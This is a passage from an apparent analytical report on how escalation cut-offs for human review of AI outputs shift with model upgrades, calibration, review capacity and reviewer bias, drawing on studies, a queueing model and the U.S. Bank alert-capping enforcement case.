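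These thresholds are the models' defaults. None is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not mention costs. Neither model size nor family predicts the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalates much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The company's 5% cut-off corresponds to a threshold of 95%, which none of the eight models matches.

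DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. They ran the model without a stated accuracy, recorded its escalation rate, and looked up which stated accuracy had produced the same rate before. This implied accuracy was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method assumes that a model applies the same escalation threshold with and without a stated accuracy, which may not hold. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual average of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

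They then tried to move the thresholds. They treated a wrong action as four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for acting, and counted how often a model made the better choice by that measure. The runs with reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition.

| Share of cheaper choices | Baseline | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
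| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen only when it could also reason at length before choosing. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Fine-tuning worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the signal, calculated the expected cost and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model then made the right choice in essentially every test, including on the film data, which was not used in training. Without the signal, its score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at the 4-to-1 cost ratio, because it made up an accuracy figure, typically 75% to 85%, and did correct arithmetic on it. The training taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own reliability, so a company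 using it would still need a calibrated estimate from another source.

### Replacing the model

If models differ this much, swapping one for another can change the escalation criteria even when the prompt and written policy stay the same. If a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini in an agent that decides when to ask for help, the risk of error at which the agent escalates half the time would rise from about 9% to about 47%. This is an inference, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared models side by side and did not follow any deployment through an upgrade.

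The closest direct measurement is of language models that grade other work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals using the same prompts. It found three kinds of change, each of which affects a cut-off differently.

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. A general shift like this moves the effective cut-off, much as a constant bias does.
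- The order of the proposals also changed. The set of proposals in the top 30% changed by 37% between the Qwen versions and by 39% between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. No new cut-off can restore the old selection when items have traded places.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and the top 30% changed by 59%. With scores like these, a cut-off sends people either almost everything or almost nothing.

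Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so an engineer who read a few outputs would probably have seen nothing wrong. The same model could still tell good work from bad on code reviews, so success on one task does not guarantee success on another. Zhang and Yang studied research proposals, not escalation decisions, but many pipelines use a model's score in the same way. The study isolates the effect of the model version because nothing else changed.

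*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examines four US health systems that tuned version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on their own patients and used it instead of version 1 to trigger alerts. Version 2 ranked patients better at every site. Both versions give scores from 0 to 100. With version 2, the cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. A shared cut-off of 25 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. A hospital that copies another's cut-off, or keeps its own after an upgrade, cannot assume that it will select the same patients.

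Newer models are often better calibrated, but an operator can't count on it. Of the 15 models ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score, 0.367, even though it was among the most recent Google models in the test and the older 2.5 generation was included. Guessing at random among the four answers with a stated confidence of 25% would have scored 0.1875. Changing the prompt can affect calibration as much as changing the model. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that redesigned prompts substantially improved calibration for every GPT, Claude and Gemini model tested, old and new. An engineer who rewrites the instructions to get clearer answers may therefore also change when the pipeline sends outputs to human review.

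A company that wants to know which outputs its cut-off selects after a model upgrade has to measure this on its own cases, because developers' documentation is little help. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models released since GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration measurements in any of them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that updates to proprietary models may alter both their answers and their calibration, and limits its conclusions to the recorded versions and dates.

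### Unfamiliar inputs and review quotas

A pipeline can also have a safeguard that overrides the confidence score when the inputs look unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues' system for predicting when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon measures how far each day's weather and river readings are from the training data. If they are farther away than those of 95% of the training days, the system treats the risk of error as at least 50%. Given the penalties the study assigns to false alarms and missed hot days, that risk is always high enough to make review the better choice.

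The model was then applied, without retraining, to ten other river stations. It had been wrong on 7.3% of days on its home river, but was wrong on between 33.6% and 82.8% of days at the new stations. The safeguard flagged every day at every station, so the system escalated every case, which meant one review a day at each station. With reviewers who never made mistakes, escalating every case had the lowest cost of any policy at eight of the ten stations.

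Chow's rule, which relies on the model's own confidence, was the lowest-cost policy on the home river, where it sent 31.0% of days to review. At the new stations, it sent between 8.2% and 35.6% of days to review and was never the lowest-cost policy. The model made many times more errors there, but its confidence scores barely reflected the increase.

The safeguard detects that the data have changed, but not which predictions are wrong. It would also miss a change in the relationship between readings and water temperature if the readings looked normal. It protected against errors at the new stations only because people reviewed everything, which few organisations can afford to do.

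Yu and colleagues therefore also tested fixed quotas, under which every policy had to review exactly 10%, 30% or 50% of days. The safeguard chose days hardly better than Chow's rule did, so detecting the shift brought almost no benefit once the number of reviews was fixed. With a 50% quota and reviewers who were right 95% of the time, the average daily cost was equivalent to 1.773 reviews with the safeguard, 1.778 with Chow's rule and 1.865 with no review at all. The reviewers were simulated, and a fixed quota forces some reviews that aren't worthwhile, so an upper limit would do at least as well. Yu and colleagues conclude that a system that needs 100% review should be calibrated on local data before anyone relies on it for long.

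## Cut-offs set by staffing and cost

Sometimes the cut-off moves because the review team has run out of time, even though the inputs and scores are fine. Suppose the company's volume grows by half, to 150,000 outputs a day, with the same mix of risks. At the 5% cut-off, the pipeline escalates 4,500 items a day, but the team can review only 4,000. The backlog grows by 500 items a day, so after eight days a newly escalated item waits a full day for a reviewer. A supervisor then raises the cut-off to 6%, which reduces escalations to 4,000 a day.

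At first this costs the company very little. If the 500 items between 5% and 6% have an average risk of 5.4%, they contain 27 errors a day. Missing those errors costs $1,080, while reviewing the items would have cost $1,000. The company therefore loses $80 a day, but the backlog stops growing.

When volume reaches 200,000, the supervisor has to raise the cut-off to about 8.5% to keep the queue at 4,000. Each day, 2,000 items that would have gone to a person under the 5% cut-off now skip review. If 6.5% of them are wrong, the company saves $4,000 a day on reviews but misses 130 more errors, which cost $5,200.

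| Outputs per day | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 5% | 6% | 8.5% |
| Escalated items | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Escalation rate | 3% | 2.7% | 2% |
| Errors found in the queue | 600 | 873 | 1,070 |
| Queue precision | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| Daily loss from the higher cut-off | $0 | $80 | $1,200 |

The company clears four times as many extra items in the last column as in the middle one, but its loss is fifteen times as large, because each increase lets through riskier items than the one before. At 200,000 outputs a day, the company should hire more reviewers, since enough to review another 2,000 items would cost $4,000 a day and save $5,200.

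The company may still not hire. The $4,000 appears in the review budget, but the $5,200 is spread over customers who may never complain, and nobody knows the figure unless someone checks cleared items. Queue precision has also risen from 20% to 27%, so the team seems to be wasting less time on false alarms. The higher cut-off has stopped the backlog from growing, and that growth was the most visible argument for hiring. A manager who is responsible for the review budget therefore has good reasons to raise the cut-off when the team is busy and few reasons to lower it afterwards.

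### A price for a place in the queue

Chow's cost rule treats the cost of a review as fixed. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) argues that this is wrong for a team of fixed size, because each item sent to the team makes other items wait. The paper models the review team as a queue and studies how the cut-off should change from moment to moment.

In their model, the state of the system consists of the backlog q, which is the number of items waiting or under review, and θ, which measures how far the AI model's reliability has degraded. When an item with risk score s arrives, the pipeline can automate it at an expected cost of c_auto(s, θ), which rises with both the score and the degradation. Sending the item to a person instead incurs a fee c_h and makes the queue one item longer. Each item adds to the cost of delay for as long as it stays in the queue.

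Let V(q, θ) be the expected total of all future costs from a given state, with later costs discounted, if the pipeline makes the best choice every time. The best rule is then to escalate when

c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

In words, the pipeline should escalate when the expected cost of automating is at least the review fee plus the marginal cost of a longer queue (the term in brackets). Wang and Rachev call this marginal cost the *shadow price* of capacity, since it is a real cost that is never billed. If waiting were free, the term would be zero and the rule would be the same as Chow's. Suppose that one more item in the company's queue causes $1.20 worth of delay. A review then costs $3.20 in total, and the cut-off should be 8% instead of 5%.

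The cut-off should rise as the backlog grows. An item that arrives when reviewers are free delays hardly any others, but one that joins a long queue waits longer and delays everything that arrives before the queue next empties, which takes longer when the queue is long. The shadow price therefore rises with the length of the queue, and an item must be riskier to justify a place. Wang and Rachev call this *congestion shedding*. One step of their proof is loosely argued, but the result agrees with older work on admission to queues.

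When the model degrades, each score stands for a higher expected loss, which is a reason to lower the cut-off. But the team should also expect more escalations while the degradation lasts, which makes places in the queue more valuable and is a reason to raise it. Wang and Rachev prove that the cut-off should fall if the first effect is at least as large as the second for every score and every queue length. That condition is very strict, because items with scores near zero stay almost harmless even when the model degrades. In their simulation the cut-off falls even though the condition probably fails, so the cut-off may also need to fall in cases the proof doesn't cover.

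The pipeline also has to detect when its model has degraded, which is harder than measuring the length of the queue. The theory assumes that this detection never fails. For practical use, Wang and Rachev suggest statistical tests that detect changes in the inputs, but these can miss an attack like the one on long-standing accounts, where the fraudulent payments looked ordinary.

A company could apply the rule with a table that gives a cut-off for each queue length. Unlike the supervisor's 6%, this cut-off falls automatically when the queue shortens. But if the queue never shortens, the cut-off stays high all year.

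### The capacity limit

No choice of cut-offs can make up for a team that is too small. To find how much review capacity is needed, Wang and Rachev set a tolerance for the expected cost of errors among automated items. For each state of the model, this gives the highest cut-off that stays within the tolerance, and therefore the smallest number of items that people must review. They then average this workload across states, weighted by how often each state occurs. If the average is below what the team can handle, some policy keeps errors within the tolerance and the queue finite. If it is above, then under any policy either the queue grows without end or the pipeline clears items that people should have reviewed.

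Suppose the company will accept missed errors that cost an average of 16 cents per output, the same as at the start. The highest permitted cut-off is then 5%, and people must review 3% of outputs. A team that can review 4,000 items a day reaches its limit at about 133,000 outputs a day. At 150,000, the supervisor can keep the queue under control only by letting missed errors cost slightly more than 16 cents per output.

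The limit can also matter at the original volume of 100,000. If every item's risk doubles and the scores stay the same, as in the earlier example, people would have to review about 14,000 items a day to stay within the tolerance. These are the 12,000 items with scores of 1% or more and roughly 2,000 of the riskiest items below that. If this happens on one day in ten, the average required workload is 4,100, which is more than the team can handle. If it happens on one day in twenty, the average is 3,550 and the queue is stable, meaning that it doesn't grow forever. But each bad day still leaves 10,000 items waiting. The team has room for only 1,000 extra items on a normal day, so it needs ten days to catch up, which can be far too long for a customer waiting on a payment.

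Beyond the limit, Wang and Rachev advise managers to stop adjusting cut-offs and either hire more reviewers or accept fewer tasks. The company could also improve its model so that fewer items need review, but that takes time.

### The simulation

Wang and Rachev tested the theory in a 10,000-minute simulation of a content moderation team. Ten tasks arrive each minute, and each of five reviewers can handle 1.2 a minute. The model works normally for 20 minutes on average and then degrades for five, which doubles the expected cost of automating each task. A review costs 2, and each task in the queue costs 0.5 a minute.

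Researchers compared three policies. The static policy keeps one cut-off throughout, the drift-blind policy adjusts the cut-off to the queue, and the optimal policy adjusts it to both the queue and the state of the model.

| Policy | Average total cost | Severe errors | Average number of tasks in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 58.37 | 40.85% | 0.22 |
| Drift-blind | 27.00 | 4.65% | 5.78 |
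| Optimal | 26.05 | 2.54% | 6.14 |

The optimal policy costs 55% less than the static one, and 97% of that saving comes from tracking the queue. Tracking the model's reliability as well lowers the cost by only another 3.5%, although it cuts severe errors by almost half. An operator with no good way of detecting drift can therefore still get most of the saving by tracking the queue, which is easier.

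The static policy was a weak baseline, though. Wang and Rachev say it built up "massive queues" during bursts, but its average queue was 0.22 tasks, so the five reviewers were almost idle. Each could review 1.2 tasks a minute, but together they can have reviewed at most about 0.26 a minute, or less than 3% of arrivals, so the fixed cut-off was evidently very high. At the paper's stated costs, a fixed cut-off that sent half of all tasks to review would cost about 22 a minute, compared with 64 for no review at all, though the published totals are normalised and may be on a different scale. The simulation therefore shows that a badly chosen fixed cut-off is expensive, but it provides little evidence of how much a well-chosen one loses by staying fixed.

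The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers each handling 1.2 tasks a minute make 6.0. If the pipeline compared only the review fee with the cost of automating, without accounting for waiting, it would send an average of about 6.8 tasks a minute to review, which the team could handle at a capacity of 7.5 but not 6.0.

Finally, the simulated reviewers never make mistakes or tire, which Wang and Rachev acknowledge as a limitation. If reviewers become less accurate when the backlog is long, escalating too many outputs harms accuracy as well as speed.

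### U.S. Bank

For at least five years, U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, matched its monitoring for money laundering to the size of its staff. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) largely agree on how it did this.

U.S. Bank began using a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace in 2004. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored each transaction monthly for how unusual it was for the customer, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set a fixed number of alerts per month instead of a minimum score. With a fixed number, the score needed to trigger an alert rises as a bank grows, because the same number of alerts is drawn from more accounts. U.S. Bank also lowered the limit from 1,500 alerts a month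 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown.

In 2005 the bank added a set of rules called Queries. It eventually had 22 and capped the six that produced the most alerts. Under a 90-day rule, a query also could not raise a new alert on an account that had already had one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the earlier alert had led the bank to file a suspicious activity report. In a review of three queries for 2013, the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts by FinCEN's count, or as many as 6,000 by the U.S. Department of Justice's.

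Staffing explains most of this. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it still had about 30. It paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired some of them away. By 2007 an employee had noted that the number of query alerts depended increasingly on staffing levels alone and called this "a risk item". In December 2009 the head of the anti-money-laundering department wrote to the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". According to FinCEN, the memo projected 47% more alerts and 123% more inquiries from law enforcement. The department head brought up the workload again in April 2010 and asked to discuss hiring, but the bank kept the caps and did not hire enough people.

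The bank had good evidence of how much suspicious activity the caps left unreviewed. From 2007 it tested its queries below the threshold by having investigators review a sample of the alerts just short of the limits. If few of these alerts had led to reports, the limits would have been about right or even too generous. According to FinCEN, staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Department of Justice gives averages of between 30% and 80%.

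Such a test measures the risk right at the cut-off. Under the cost rule, a cut-off where that risk is 50% is correct only if a missed report costs at most twice as much as a review. The law also requires banks to report suspicious transactions, so U.S. Bank would have had difficulty defending such a low cost for a missed report.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that investigators would see more alerts. The bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concludes that it did so because the tests showed an ongoing problem that the bank was failing to address. The department head had warned in the 2009 memo that a regulator could easily argue the results should lead to more alerts.

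The OCC had warned the bank several times against basing its monitoring on staffing levels. When new officials took over the anti-money-laundering programme in 2012, their predecessors discouraged them from removing the caps or telling the OCC about them, saying that the regulator already knew and had at least tacitly approved. In 2013 employees prepared slides for the chief executive that listed the caps among the programme's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed those references. An internal memo that year described the programme as an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC. In June 2014 questions from the regulator led the bank's chief risk officer to bring in outside lawyers, and the bank began to correct its procedures only after that.

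### What the caps had hidden

Several estimates of the damage measure different things. In 2014 a consultant examined 68 accounts that queries had flagged the year before but that fell below the alert limits. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). For Security Blanket, the figure was 21 of 97 accounts (22%).

The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed another 561 reports if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 alerts a month between April 2006 and December 2008 instead of cutting it to 500. Investigators would have had to review up to 16,500 more alerts, or about 29 for each additional report. When the bank tested transactions just below the limits on the queries, it found about one report for every two transactions reviewed. The periods and methods differ, but the gap is wide enough that the bank could probably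 have found more suspicious activity with the same staff by moving some investigators from Security Blanket to the capped queries. The bank could easily miss this difference because it set a separate fixed limit for each.

After the caps ended, the bank reviewed several six-month periods and filed the reports it had missed. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million in suspicious activity, to the suppressed alerts. In total, the reviews, including those of high-risk customers and of Western Union transfers that the system had not monitored, produced 24,179 alerts and 2,121 late reports. These totals cover only part of the time the caps were in place, so they understate the number of missed reports.

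The parent company admitted that it had wilfully failed to maintain an effective programme and agreed to forfeit $528 million. FinCEN assessed a $185 million penalty, part of which the forfeiture covered, and the OCC fined the bank $75 million. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. FinCEN's director said that subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised".

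### The case for fewer alerts

Operators still have a strong case for limiting alerts of little value. In U.S. Bank's own reviews of past transactions, only about one in eleven alerts led to a report. An investigator who works through ten false alarms has less time for the eleventh alert, which may wait for weeks if the queue is long. Lowering the cut-off without hiring anyone can therefore delay the most important cases. Meta has made a related argument about moderating posts, where too many interventions also burden people who have done nothing wrong.

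US regulators accept part of this argument. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual that federal bank examiners use, acknowledges that a bank cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) recounts that many in the financial sector have complained about the burden of these reports and questioned their value. In October 2025, five federal regulators issued answers to common questions about the reports. The FFIEC manual describes the answers as helping banks focus on what is most valuable to law enforcement.

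FinCEN's *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026) summarises a proposed rule that would go further by giving financial institutions more discretion to move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas, and away from a "check-the-box" exercise. The Federal Reserve proposed matching requirements in July 2026. Its supervision would then focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

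The argument for fewer alerts would not have helped U.S. Bank much. It depends on knowing which alerts have little value, and the bank's tests had found that about half of the transactions just below its limits were worth reporting. When the bank stopped testing, it also lost the evidence that could have justified different limits. The 90-day rule is even harder to defend on these grounds, because it ignored both the current risk and the outcome of the last alert.

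### Rationing and concealment

Review teams have limited time, so regulators have had to decide how far staffing may determine what gets reviewed. The FFIEC's procedures for examiners state that the number of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" implies that a bank may consider staffing if it also considers risk. Managers must document their thresholds, test them periodically, and be able to explain how they suit the bank's risks.

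The New York Department of Financial Services considered a stricter approach in its *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*. The original proposal would have forbidden banks from changing their monitoring because they lacked the resources to review the alerts. The final version, from 2016, dropped that ban. If a bank finds that part of its programme needs material improvement, it must instead document the problem and what it is doing about it, and keep the record available for inspection. A bank may therefore admit to a shortage of reviewers but has to fix it. This seems more realistic than a ban, because a bank that cannot hire enough investigators in time has to leave some alerts unread whatever the rule is.

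Whether rationing is defensible or amounts to concealment therefore depends mainly on what managers do once they know they are missing things. TD Bank's managers put off monitoring Zelle properly while working under a flat budget, and Bank of America kept testing below its cut-off for years before lowering it. U.S. Bank went further: it ended the tests and hid the caps from the people who could have ordered a change. Had it told its chief executive and the OCC that it could review only 500 Security Blanket alerts a month, and shown them the test results, they could have decided years earlier whether the limit was acceptable.

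The company's supervisor can raise the cut-off to 6% openly. The supervisor would record the date, the reason and the expected 27 extra missed errors a day, and tell both whoever is responsible for those losses and whoever pays for the reviews. The team would keep reviewing a few items between 5% and 6% to check that estimate. The supervisor would also record a date for lowering the cut-off again or asking for more reviewers. If volume then reaches 200,000 and the cut-off has to rise to 8.5%, the person deciding whether to hire will have both the $4,000 and the $5,200 figures.

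## How reviewers' own standards shift

Even when the right outputs reach the queue, reviewers can change what they count as bad, and they may not notice. Psychologists have long studied this shift in people who look for tumours, weapons and forged documents. They find that people's standards depend partly on how many bad items they have seen lately and on whether anyone tells them when they are wrong.

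### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory* separates two things that an error rate mixes together. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a reviewer tells bad items from good ones. The *criterion*, written c, is the reviewer's standard for calling an item bad. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H (the share of bad items that the reviewer calls bad) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of good items that the reviewer calls bad):

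d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with a criterion of zero approves bad items at the same rate as they reject good ones. A reviewer with a higher criterion approves more of both the good and the bad items.

In most of the earlier examples, the company's reviewers never made mistakes. Suppose instead that they have a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0, so they catch 84% of bad items and wrongly reject 16% of good ones. In a queue of 3,000 items with 600 errors, they miss 95 errors and wrongly reject 381 good outputs. If their criterion rises to 0.5, they miss 185 errors and wrongly reject 160 good outputs. They can still tell good from bad equally well, and they make fewer mistakes in total (345 instead of 476). But if a missed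 error costs $40 and a wrong rejection $10, the cost of their mistakes rises from about $7,600 to $9,000 a day.

The best criterion depends on those costs and on p, the share of bad items in the queue:

best c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a miss)] / d′

The best criterion for the company's queue, where p is 20%, is 0. If p falls to 5%, the best criterion is 0.78. Reviewers who approve more when bad items become rare may therefore be right to do so, but they can easily go too far. Someone who tries only to be right as often as possible treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and for that goal the best criterion at 5% is 1.47. Reviewers would catch 59% of the errors in the queue at 0.78, but only 32% at 1.47.

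### Two opposite findings

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched for a target that was present about half the time in one condition and at most 30% of the time in the other. Their criterion was higher when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. In some experiments, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The average shift in criterion is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

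People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. This could matter for reviewers of long outputs, who have to find an error before they can judge how serious it is.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the other direction. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, in colours from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue and got no feedback on their answers. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. The first group judged the same colours the same way at the end as at the start, while the second began calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

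Levari and colleagues then tried to make the effect go away:

- They told 39 students at the outset whether blue dots would become rarer.
- In a study with 91 students, they told some to judge each colour the same way every time, and offered some of these $10 if they were among the five most consistent.
- With 37 students, they compared the gradual decline with a sudden drop to 6%.

The effect appeared every time. In the paper's statistical model, the effect was smaller with the prize than without any instruction, but the instruction alone did not reduce it. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common instead, with 22 students calling fewer of the in-between dots blue.

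The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. In the study most similar to a review queue, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ and c, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether an ambiguous proposal is unethical. Many reviewers of AI outputs also have to make judgments that have no objectively correct answer.

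The two findings imply opposite outcomes for a company whose model improves. If its reviewers show the low-prevalence effect, they will approve a larger share of the remaining errors. If they start counting more things as errors, as the students in Levari's study did, they will reject outputs they used to approve and may never notice that the model has improved.

### The role of feedback

Much of the difference comes from feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people do the dot task twice, once being told after every answer whether it was right and once without being told. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200 of 600 trials. Once blue was rare, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either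 case.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people attend to different things depending on whether they get feedback. Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 judges 1,000 dots. If half are blue, the person makes 79 misses and 79 false alarms. If 10% are blue, the person makes 16 misses and 143 false alarms. With feedback on every mistake, the person now hears about nine false alarms for each miss and becomes reluctant to say "blue". Without feedback, the person notices only that they keep answering "not blue". They may suspect that they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and start to say it more often.

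A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave the same result with feedback. Without feedback, people widened the category only if they had not yet done the part with feedback. Those who had done that part first kept the high criterion they had learned. The widening is therefore the less robust of the two effects, and later studies support this.

In search tasks, feedback also changes the size of the shift, but not its direction. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial enlarged the rise in the criterion by almost one standard deviation. Summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but the evidence for this came from a single publication. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces, where people seldom get feedback.

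### Professionals

Experienced people are better at telling good from bad, but their criterion still shifts. In Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals, most of them medical technologists, looked at photographs of white blood cells and picked out the abnormal ones that can indicate leukaemia. The professionals were right 80% of the time and the novices 68%. Partway through, the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups raised their criterion for calling a cell abnormal, the professionals by less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. Professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year shifted similarly to those who examined fewer than 500, but with nine people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable.

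The professionals who began without feedback started with a criterion of 0.37, while novices who began the same way started near zero. The professionals may have brought the higher criterion from work in which abnormal cells are rare. Novices who had just finished the part with feedback, where abnormal cells had become rare, carried a criterion of 0.89 into the next part. Half the cells in that part were abnormal, but nobody told the novices, and they did not adjust over 120 trials.

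Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, measured this carry-over on a much larger scale. On a phone app, 803 people, many of them medical students, made more than 300,000 judgements of whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 images, of which either 50% or 20% were melanomas. When people received feedback, their criterion was higher in the 20% blocks. Without feedback, it was 0.34 in the 50% blocks and 0.31 in the 20% blocks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

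After a 20% block with feedback, people had a higher criterion in the next block, whatever that block contained, and after a 50% block with feedback they had a lower one. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on what followed. The shifts were modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, but they were as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and a gap of a day or more between blocks did not significantly weaken them. A reviewer who moves to a new queue may therefore keep using a criterion that suited the old one.

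Checking identity documents is closer to the work of a review team, because the reviewer either accepts a case or stops it. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, found that untrained people accept more fake IDs when fakes are rare, and that feedback makes this worse. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, repeated the test with people who check IDs for a living. About a third of the 1,462 participants in the largest of their three experiments were bar staff, security guards, police officers or other professionals. Each participant compared 100 videos of a face with a passport photograph, and the two showed different people in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases.

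When mismatches were rare, professionals accepted them about as often as everyone else did. Neither years of experience nor days of training predicted who would catch them. Feedback did not help, even when it made people look again at the pair they had got wrong. In this task, people's sensitivity was also lower when mismatches were rare than when they made up half of all cases, so the extra errors did not come from the criterion alone.

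Weatherford and colleagues found that professionals who used digital aids to check IDs at work wrongly accepted about 12 percentage points more of the mismatches than those who did not. This may be relevant to people who work alongside AI, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not test any of the aids, which ranged from watermark readers to face-matching software.

### What to expect in a review queue

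Reviewers of AI outputs seldom learn right away whether a decision was correct. Laboratory evidence suggests that this lack of immediate feedback alone should leave their criterion unchanged or lower it somewhat when bad items become rare. But reviewers may know that bad items are rare without any feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe earlier experiments in which people who knew the rate in advance raised their criterion even though nobody corrected them. A dashboard showing reviewers a queue precision of 5% could plausibly have the same effect.

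Partial feedback can lead reviewers to approve more or reject more, depending on which mistakes it reveals. In Wolfe's example, airport screeners find out at once when they stop a harmless bag, because someone opens it, but probably nobody tells them about a weapon they let through. Similarly, a reviewer who hears from annoyed colleagues about every wrong rejection, but never about a wrong approval, has a reason to approve more. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated reports of misses had the opposite effect and made people too ready to report cancer.

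The direction of the shift matters a good deal for the company's figures. Suppose its model improves, and the queue still holds 3,000 items a day but only 150 are wrong, down from 600. The reviewers' sensitivity stays at 2. The table shows what the company would record if their criterion stayed at 0, rose to 0.5 or fell to −0.5.

| | Before | Criterion unchanged | Criterion rises | Criterion falls |
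|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong items in the queue | 600 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Errors caught | 505 | 126 | 104 | 140 |
| Errors approved | 95 | 24 | 46 | 10 |
| Good items rejected | 381 | 452 | 190 | 879 |
| Recorded queue precision | 30% | 19% | 10% | 34% |

True queue precision has fallen from 20% to 5% in all three cases. If the reviewers' criterion falls, recorded precision goes up, and a manager would conclude that the model had become worse. If the criterion rises, recorded precision is 10%, which again looks like a reason to raise the cut-off, and reviewers let through almost a third of the remaining errors. The company cannot distinguish these cases using only the reviewers' decisions, so it needs some items whose correct answer it already knows, such as test items planted in the queue.

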